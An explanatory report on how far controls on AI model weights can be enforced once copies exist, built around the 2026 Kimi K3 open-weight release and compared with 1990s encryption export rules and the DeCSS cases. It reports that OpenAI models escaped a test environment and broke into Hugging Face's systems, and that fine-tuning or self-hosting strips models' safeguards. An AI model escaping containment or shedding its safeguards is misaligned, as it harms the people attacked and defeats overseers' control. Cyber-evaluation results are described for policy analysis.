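# How enforceable are controls on distributing AI model weights once they exist?

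## What are model weights, and what would it mean to control their spread?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Developers store them in files, and anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the files secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Governments and owners may want to limit who holds weight files to prevent misuse, keep the technology from a rival state or protect an investment. A distribution control is any legal, contractual or technical measure meant to stop or limit the sharing of these files. How much a control can achieve once copies exist outside the owner's hands depends on how weight files work, who already has them and what counts as success.

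### How a weight file works

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the numbers encode grammar, facts, programming and much else. These numbers are called weights, or parameters.

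Running the finished model is called *inference*. The software cuts the user's text into short fragments (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The developer has no part in this. The arithmetic works the same way on anyone's machine, and the software can run an ordinary weight file without contacting a server or checking a license key.

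*Fine-tuning* briefly resumes training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model better at reading medical records or at Swahili. It usually costs far less than the original training. It can also undo safeguards, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests and further training can change that behavior. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick prompts.

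A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses them over any downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems* compares two releases. When outside evaluators found that a newly released hosted model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the developer could reverse the release. OpenAI had no way to reverse its release of the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month.

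### The release of Kimi K3

The question became pressing on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model and opened it to users through its own apps and programming interface. The company promised to publish the weights by July 27. It conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said K3 beat the others it had tested.

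Independent rankings broadly agreed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index with a score of 57, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on that index, scored 51. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that K3 came second on the Vals AI index and first in a ranking for front-end coding. K3 can fairly be described as close to the leading closed models but not level with them, and it was well short of them on some dangerous skills.

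One of those skills was cyberattack, which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested in the days before K3's weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the best models managed on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders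 and a deliberate way in.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded a download of 1.56 terabytes and found seven companies already selling access to K3 that day through OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to firms hosting a model. Until then, Moonshot's computing capacity had limited how many people could use K3. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company had stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it couldn't meet demand. Publishing the weights removed that limit, along with Moonshot's ability to see or refuse users. Officials in Washington and Beijing were by then discussing restrictions, but the files were already public.

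K3 is no longer the newest of its line. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4.

### Who holds the weights

Four situations call for different controls, and people often run them together.

In the simplest arrangement, only the developer holds the weights. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT send in questions and get answers back, while the weights stay on machines the company owns or rents. Controlling distribution then means protecting the weights from thieves and careless staff.

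A developer may also share weights under contract with a cloud company, a chipmaker or a research group. The developer knows every recipient and can audit or sue them, but each recipient is another place the weights could leak from. Such sharing is probably more common than the public knows. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that eight Chinese chipmakers were running the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their hardware the day it was released, which is hard to explain unless they had some form of early access.

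Leaked weights are weights that have left their owner's control without permission. At first only some people have them, though nobody knows how many, and the owner usually learns of the leak after the first copies have been passed on. Most people who might want the file still lack it, so a quick response can matter.

Finally, a developer may release the weights to the public, as Moonshot did with K3. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, a term that Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves for models whose makers also disclose the code that produced the weights and information about the training data. Published weights may also carry license conditions. According to Willison, K3's license requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and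 its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any twelve months.

Even if a leaked file in time becomes as easy to download as a published one, the legal difference remains. A bank can use K3 within its license and tell its auditors so, but it has no permission to use a leaked copy of a closed model.

### Who can be reached

The developer is the easiest party to control, at least before release, when it alone decides whether to publish and what to publish. For example, Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the open release would not advance what free models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's own figures for a test of exploiting real software flaws: a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%.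 The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released version still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. After release, a developer can take down its own page and sue people who break the license, but it has little control over strangers who have the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer's internal controls do not extend to those who fine-tune, host or redeploy the model.

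Hosting platforms, the sites from which people download files, come next. The big ones are few, have offices and lawyers, and can remove a page quickly. Before K3's release, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown clock for the weights, with 230 people signed up to be notified. An official who wanted to stop that download would have known to contact Hugging Face. But another host can put up a mirror, a copy of the file, in a country where the official has no authority, and people can pass files directly to each other without a host.

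Search engines and sites that post links do not hold the file, so acting against them makes copies harder for casual users to find but leaves every copy in place. Search companies are convenient targets because a handful of them handle most queries, but links in private chat groups are mostly out of reach.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which people run large models. They know who pays the bill, and a government can license, fine or inspect them. But they may not know which model a customer is running, and finding out could mean examining customers' private workloads.

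Controls are hardest to enforce against individual users, because there are many of them and a model on a private machine sends no signal to anyone. Large institutions are easier to control because they have procurement rules and something to lose. Sharma notes that every limit the US Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing.

### Delay, friction and deterrence

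A control can do something useful without wiping out every copy, and three effects are worth measuring separately.

*Delay* is the extra time before a given group obtains or can use the file. Moonshot's release schedule delayed everyone who wanted to run K3 on their own machines by eleven days. The British and American testers published their first results during that time, on July 23.

*Friction* is the extra cost, effort, skill or risk of obtaining or using the file. If a platform removes the page for a leaked model, a would-be user has to find another copy, work out whether it is complete, and worry about whether someone has hidden malware in it. This may take an expert an hour, while a curious beginner may give up.

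*Deterrence* means that people or firms choose not to copy, host, sell or use the file because they fear the consequences. The K3 license is a small example. Nothing in the file stops a large hosting company from selling access without Moonshot's agreement. The license has deterred the company if it signs an agreement with Moonshot, or decides not to sell access, because it expects a lawsuit otherwise.

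These effects may not reach the same people. A threat of fines might keep every listed company away from a leaked model but not deter a criminal group. If the model is missing from search results, that might stop a beginner without affecting the companies or the criminals.

### Why a surviving copy does not settle the matter

A copy of published weights will nearly always be online somewhere. As Sharma says, anyone who has downloaded a weight file can copy it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. People who doubt that controls can work often point to these surviving copies, but a surviving copy shows only that a determined enough person can get the file, not how many people have it, how long they waited, or how many never tried.

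For some dangers, one copy of the weights is enough. Making the file inconvenient for the public to get does little to stop a hostile intelligence service, for example. An attacker who has the weights may not need much money either. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. For dangers that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or harassment, keeping most people away from the file would help considerably even if some copies survived.

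In either case, the effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a group gets a model of a certain ability on date *T* with the control in force, and would have got one on date *T*₀ without it, the delay is *T* − *T*₀. A fall in downloads after a ban is weak evidence by itself that the ban worked, because people may have been moving to a newer model anyway.

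The formula refers to a model of a certain ability, which matters because substitutes arrive quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day its own weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, while Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and the lag for cyber skills at six to seven months.

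Suppose someone leaks the weights of a leading closed model and the owner suppresses every copy on the first day. The people who would have used the leak can wait and download an open-weight model with about the same scores. On these figures, even perfect suppression delays them by at most about two to seven months, as long as developers keep publishing open weights. This limit is rough, because equal test scores do not guarantee equal ability at the task someone cares about, and a rule that also stopped the next open release would lengthen the wait.

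Likewise, if a ban on distributing K3 had worked perfectly on July 27, the public would still have had GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57 for K3, and 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 32%. The ban could have withheld at most that difference, until the next comparable release.

A control also hurts people with good reasons to use the file. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyze the attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked much of the work because the material looked like an attack in progress. Uren writes that the company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and kept its sensitive data in house. A rule that deterred the company from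 using Chinese open-weight models would have counted as a success, even though it would have slowed the company's response to the attack.

Governments and owners have tried to restrict the spread of encryption software, a program for decrypting DVDs, leaked source code, and pirated music and films. None of these was quite like a set of model weights, but we can judge all the controls by how much delay, friction and deterrence they produced compared with what would have happened without them, which groups felt those effects, and what burdens they placed on everyone else.

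## What did export controls on encryption achieve?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States controlled its export as it did that of weapons. Encryption equipment and programs were on the US Munitions List, and anyone who wanted to send them abroad needed a license from the State Department. By the 1990s people could fit a strong encryption program on a floppy disk or send it abroad over a telephone line. The government still kept the controls for most of that decade, so the episode gives some idea of what a state can gain by restricting software that anyone can copy.

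The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress ordered from a panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances. The panel said the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to keep officials informed, since a company that wanted a license had to show them its product. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and make eavesdropping harder, but they hoped to delay this. The controls should therefore be judged by how long they delayed it, and for whom.

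### Licenses and the 40-bit limit

A munitions license covered a particular product and a particular customer. Approval could take weeks or months, officials could refuse without explaining why, and no court could review the decision. According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the law also took no account of whether a refusal would be effective, so officials could block a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country.

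In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up some exports. Companies could export mass-market programs with little delay if the programs used one of two approved encryption methods and keys no longer than 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion keys. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key protecting a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single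 $83,000 computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government used for its own unclassified data, would have taken about 2,700 years, and trying every 128-bit key would have taken around 10²⁵ years.

The National Research Council found no technical reasoning behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Even keys this weak were a problem for the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. If only a few people encrypt, the system can pick out their messages because they are encrypted, but if a large share of the world's traffic is encrypted, even weakly, it can't tell which messages to keep and runs out of storage. The agency therefore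 had more to fear from ordinary software that encrypted everything automatically than from a few experts with an unbreakable program.

### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Such a program was already circulating before the 40-bit deal. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose messages passed automatically between computers in many countries.

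A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996, and declined to say why. One of them, William Keane, told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in a mailing-list post, McCullagh's *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996). By then PGP had been public for four and a half years, and although a conviction might have frightened other programmers, it could not have removed the copies people already had.

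The rules did deter people who meant to obey them. Kerberos, a program for verifying who is logging in to a computer, also contained code for encrypting messages. The National Research Council found that most sites offering Kerberos for download removed that code to stay clear of the export rules, which made the program harder to use even for checking identities, a use the rules were supposed to leave alone. One company told the council that it had removed all the encryption from a product, including parts it could have exported freely. Companies could not predict which products would get a license, and small ones without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

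Officials were unsure what counted as exporting software over the internet. A State Department letter of March 1994 appeared to allow an American site to offer encryption software if it either admitted only computers in the United States and Canada or kept the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes. In the second case, a public notice would give the folder's current name and say that the software was for American and Canadian use only. Anyone abroad who could read the notice could find the folder, so this method only slightly hindered people willing to ignore the notice, though it did more to deter those who took it seriously.

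### Printed books and the courts

While prosecutors were still investigating Zimmermann, MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book, in a typeface chosen so that a scanner could easily turn the pages back into a working file. The government never challenged the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that its publication influenced the decision to drop the case. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why the program counted as a munition on a disk when the same code was protected speech in a book.

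The State Department had already taken almost the same position. In 1994 Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked it to rule on a textbook containing several complete encryption programs. Officials decided that anyone could export the book, but that a disk with the same programs was a defense article and needed a license. Karn sued, and in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) a federal district court in Washington sided with the government. The judge was willing to assume that source code could count as speech, but held that the rules targeted what the code could do, not any idea it expressed. In 1997, after encryption had moved to the Commerce Department's rules, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free speech question.

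Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for his own encryption method. He argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a demand for government permission before publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. He won in the district court and again in 1999 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but that hearing never took place. The government loosened its rules and asked the court to declare the dispute moot, and the court agreed. Diffie and Landau think the government was delighted, because it had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code.

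Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the district court in 1998. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the question of whether the export rules violated that protection back to the lower court, to consider in light of the new rules, and no final answer followed. *Junger* is still good law in that circuit, but Bernstein's victory on appeal no longer counts as precedent. All three cases were about code that people write and read, so their bearing on model weights is uncertain.

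### From munition to email notice

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Some of the same officials moved with it, and at first little changed. For two years, companies could export 56-bit DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted such systems. In September 1998 the government allowed 56-bit exports more generally, but Diffie and Landau write that by then users around the world had come to expect 128-bit encryption.

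Congress was also turning against the controls. In 1999 a bill to relax them passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. In September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes. The rules of January 14, 2000 removed most restrictions based on key length. A company could sell a widely available product abroad after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish in thirty days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements as the review before sale, reports after export, and licenses for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

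The rules were even looser for public source code. Most published information already fell outside export controls, but the government still controlled encryption software in electronic form. From 2000, programmers could post encryption source code on the web if they told the Commerce Department where it was. A March 2021 amendment to the Export Administration Regulations removed this requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. Publishers now have to email the Commerce Department and the NSA only if their code uses non-standard cryptography, such as an unpublished method of their own. The notice lets officials look at the code but doesn't give them the power to stop its publication.

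This retreat had several causes. The internet had created a demand for encryption that businesses could not ignore. More and more software came from loose groups of programmers in many countries, so officials had no single manufacturer to license. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an operating system exported without it, because its source code was public. The military also wanted to buy commercial software instead of paying for its own, and the export rules were keeping that software weak.

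### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls had long argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and they counted the foreign products available. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar survey had found in December 1997. Foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. JCP, a British firm, called the exportable American tools "crippled", and Baltimore Technologies sold a product that gave 128-bit protection to browsers limited to 40-bit encryption. An Indian defense research agency warned that American encryption exports were too weak to rely on.

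The figure of 805 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers could confirm that at least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used methods stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Earlier rounds of the survey relied heavily on brochures, and by 1996 the team had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the listed products. When the National Research Council read some of the foreign brochures, it found a British program that accepted keys one character long and an Israeli one whose maker kept a "super-password". The panel added that American products were not necessarily better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equal in quality on average.

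Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 from outside the United States. That is fewer foreign products than in 1999, but both teams called their totals lower bounds, and hardly any of the earlier products were on the new list. Of the foreign products, 44% were free. Schneier and colleagues also report that after the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors built on its code, in France, Germany and Tanzania.

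By their account, the 1999 survey had shown that the controls "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products can't show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The controls may even have raised the number by giving foreign companies a market to themselves. Some of the products may also have had very few users. The surveys do establish that someone who wanted strong encryption in 1999, and was willing to look for it, could get it from many countries whose exports the United States did not control.

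### Slower adoption in ordinary software

Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, email program or operating system, and in the 1990s most of those products came from American companies. In a January 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. Foreign firms were selling separate security programs, which customers had to choose, install and learn. The National Research Council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet, but thought that such programs threatened intelligence gathering less because people used them less.

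Some American companies made a strong version for home and a weak one for export, but this was expensive. By Diffie and Landau's account, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A company that sold two versions had to market and support both and get them to work together, and its foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker one. Since few Americans were asking for strong encryption, many companies sold the weak version to everyone.

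Export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used at home, which no law restricted. In early 1996, the boxed version of Netscape's browser, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. The version on the internet, which foreigners could also download, had 40-bit keys. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier, and so got weaker protection. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module as the default. American users could replace it with a stronger one, but the panel expected that many would not. The FBI told the panel that export controls may well have slowed sales of encryption products inside the United States.

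Netscape also allows a rough estimate of the delay, though it is only one product. A strong version of the browser existed by early 1996, and the government stopped using key length as the main test for exports in January 2000. A foreign user who stuck to the legal export version therefore waited about four years for strong encryption. The wait was shorter for anyone who found a pirated copy of the American version or bought an add-on like Baltimore's, and banks could get stronger products all along under special exemptions.

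The delay is harder to estimate for encryption as a whole. The National Research Council pointed out that people were not using much encryption in the United States either, so the slow uptake abroad might have come from a lack of interest. Its panel thought that the controls and a lack of interest were probably both at work. Comparing other countries with the United States can't separate the two causes, because the controls had also weakened the products sold there. The panel still concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. Its reasoning seems sound: American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, the controls plainly limited what they could sell, and foreign firms had not filled the gap.

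Diffie and Landau go further, writing that the United States tried for fifty years to prevent the wide use of encryption and succeeded for forty. They opposed the controls, which gives the concession some weight. But for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so there was little demand to suppress. The controls faced a harder test in the 1990s, with a mass market and the internet, and under those conditions they lasted less than ten years.

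### Did the controls fail?

The usual verdict today is that export controls on encryption failed. *Regulating Contested Reality*, a historian's essay for Technology's Stories, is subtitled "The Failure of US Encryption Regulations." People also use the episode as a warning about AI. In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Matthew Eitel asked how the United States could enforce export controls on AI models. He quoted an assessment that the encryption controls had made foreign internet users less secure and hurt American companies, with little sign of achieving their goals.

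The verdict is right for determined users. Major powers designed their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect. From 1991, criminals and dissidents could download PGP. American companies also had legal ways around the rules, so the controls moved some of their encryption work abroad without stopping it. A company could sell its program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, the company behind the 40-bit deal, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists to write encryption software. Hoffman and colleagues noted that several American companies had bought foreign encryption firms and left the staff where they were, so that the products could ship from countries with looser rules.

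For everyone else, the controls worked for several years because they affected default settings. This most benefited the NSA, which wanted to search large amounts of ordinary traffic. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and that they had been reasonably effective for hardware but much less so for software. It recommended loosening them gradually, partly to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

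The same split would appear in any rule that works through large companies. Schneier and colleagues predicted it for a different proposal, to make companies build secret access for the police into their encryption. They expected careful criminals to switch to foreign products, so the law would mostly affect people who weren't worried about surveillance. Such a rule is useless against a careful terrorist but helps an agency that wants most of the world's email to stay readable, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the aim.

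Buyers who switched to foreign encryption products did so for commercial reasons as often as secret ones. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a US government advisory committee, it had half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Encryption brought in a tenth of Brokat's revenue or less, but it had gained the company access to customers. American companies complained loudly about such losses, though nobody could reliably measure them. Estimates of the market that the controls affected ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the National Research Council could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100.

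The controls also made American companies less secure. One multinational told the panel about a break-in at its customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hampered this because the office belonged to a Chinese company and so did not easily qualify for the exemption for firms under American control.

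### The weak keys that outlived the rules

The longest-lasting harm came to light fifteen years after the rules changed. The 1992 shortcut set a 40-bit limit on the keys that scramble messages and a 512-bit limit on the *public keys* that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Public keys have to be longer to give the same protection, because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of guessing. Diffie and Landau estimate that a public key needs about 650 bits to match a 64-bit ordinary key, so 512 bits was weak even by the standards of the late 1990s.

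Programmers had written these limits into SSL, the protocol that secures web connections, now called TLS. When a browser connects to a server, the two compare the encryption methods they support and choose one. Servers offered "export-grade" methods so that the exported browsers could connect. After 2000 nobody needed those methods, but they did no visible harm, and many operators never switched them off.

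On March 3, 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK (Factoring RSA Export Keys). RSA is an encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key, but several widely used programs had a flaw that made them accept a weak key they hadn't requested. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the data passing between the browser and the server.

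*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that the Australian state's online voting system relied on one of the vulnerable servers during a live election. This outside server still accepted export-grade keys, which the paper calls a legacy of the American export restrictions of the 1990s, although there was no reason for an Australian voting system to support them. The attack had become public less than two weeks before voting began.

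Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May 2015, used the same trick on the Diffie–Hellman exchange, another way of agreeing on a key. It didn't need the kind of browser flaw that FREAK relied on. The exchange depends on a large prime number, and many servers shared the same few primes. An attacker could do the slow part of the calculation once for a given prime and then break connections to every server that used it. According to *The problem of popular primes* (2016), 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable when the attack became public, because they still accepted 512-bit primes. Email had the same weakness. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a study of mail servers, found that almost all the export-grade exchanges used 512-bit primes, while 1,024 bits was the most common size in other exchanges.

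Browser makers and server operators fixed most of this after 2015, but some sites were never fixed. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) graded websites on their encryption settings. Of those with the lowest grade, 29% supported insecure methods, and at least four-fifths of that group still accepted export-grade ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how websites are preparing for quantum computers, still checked for export-grade keys and other old weaknesses, 26 years after the United States stopped requiring such keys.

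## What did the lawsuits over the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS achieve?

Export controls on encryption worked mainly by stopping companies before they shipped a product. In late 1999 the American film industry tried something harder when it went to court over DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled films on DVD and was already on public websites. Plaintiffs in New York and California asked judges to ban people from posting it, and prosecutors in Norway charged the teenager who had released it. Judges in the two American cases reached opposite conclusions about whether a ban makes sense once copies are widespread.

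### How DVDs were locked

A film on DVD is a digital file, so a copy of a copy looks as good as the original, and the studios would not release films on DVD without some protection. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), proposed by the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba. CSS encrypts the film, and a machine can play it only with the right keys, some stored on the disc and others in the player. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000), the ruling in the New York case, companies got the player keys by signing a license. The license was cheap, with no royalty and a fee of about $9,200 for each category of business, but it required manufacturers to keep the keys secret and barred them from building machines that let people copy the film. Hundreds of manufacturers had signed.

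The DVD encryption system, CSS, was weak. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (Eaton-Salners, 2004), a law-review note, reports that CSS used 40-bit keys, a length that American companies could then export freely, and that its design made it weaker still. Someone could break it without a key from a licensed player, so the system depended heavily on secrecy, which hundreds of companies had to maintain.

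In September 1999 an anonymous programmer worked out the decryption method and keys from a licensed software player. Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian who knew his collaborators only online, used them to write DeCSS. The program saved an unscrambled film to a computer's hard drive, where the user could play or copy it like any other file. Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. DeCSS ran only on Windows because, he said, Linux could not yet read the discs' file system. Kaplan noted that others had questioned this account, but thought whether it was true made little difference because Johansen knew that Windows users could copy films with the program.

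Pirating films with DeCSS was still slow in 2000. The studios' expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to unscramble *Sleepless in Seattle*, and the resulting file was too big to pass around easily. Shrinking it to fit on a recordable CD meant realigning the sound and picture, which took him 10 to 20 hours. He then traded it for *The Matrix* with a stranger he found in a chat room, and the exchange took about six hours. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had used DeCSS to unscramble a film and then sent it over the internet. This did not persuade Kaplan, because connections were getting faster and an investigator had already downloaded several films that came from DVDs.

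### The first three months

When DeCSS appeared online on October 6, 1999, many people were waiting for it. That July, users of Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, had discussed how to break CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, and one had advised spreading any code as widely as possible before lawyers got involved. The program's source code followed around October 25, the day the film industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS.

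The lawyers sent their first demand letters on November 4. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), they wrote to the operators or internet providers of 66 sites that month, and about 25 of the sites came down. On December 27 the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses CSS, sued every offending site operator it could identify. It told the California trial court that at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had carried DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93, or four-fifths, still did.

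The lawsuit also made people want to spread the program. On December 28 protesters handed out disks at the courthouse, along with fliers that supposedly contained the code. Others printed parts of it on T-shirts. An earlier opinion in the New York case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000), mentions a contest that offered DVDs to whoever distributed the most copies, used the most elegant method or used the "lowest tech" method. Kaplan found that the early demands had led to the removal of a considerable share of the known copies, but that the program spread more widely after the California judge refused to issue an immediate order in late December.

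It is uncertain how much of this spread the lawsuit caused. Wired News had run several stories about DeCSS in the first days of November, before most of the demand letters went out, and the program would have kept spreading anyway. The evidence of a surge came from the studios' side, which had a reason to emphasize it. The defendants were accusing the studios of waiting too long to sue, and a sudden increase in late December helped explain the timing. Still, some of the copying was plainly a reaction to the lawsuit, since people held contests to distribute the program, which is unusual for DVD software.

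### The New York order

Eight studios sued in New York on January 14, 2000. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids offering the public a technology designed mainly to get around a lock on copyrighted work. They did not have to prove that anyone had illegally copied a film. On January 20, Judge Kaplan ordered the three defendants, Shawn Reimerdes, Roman Kazan and Eric Corley, to stop posting DeCSS.

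Kazan had argued that the DMCA protected him, as a service provider, from liability for material his customers put online. Kaplan answered that Kazan had not shown he was a service provider, and that the protection covers only claims of copyright infringement anyway. On that reading, the law protected a company that unknowingly hosted a pirated film but not one that hosted DeCSS, because a claim about a tool for breaking copy protection is not an infringement claim.

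According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2009), Reimerdes and Kazan settled that spring and agreed never to post DeCSS or link to sites that offered it. Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, kept fighting the case. He had put the program on the magazine's website in November 1999 with an article about its origins. He took the file down when Kaplan ordered him to, but kept links to other sites that had it and urged readers around the world to put up mirrors. By July 2000 his list had nearly five hundred links. He could do this because the January order did not cover links. The studios' lawyers had asked for a ban on them only at the end of the hearing, and Kaplan declined to consider it so late.

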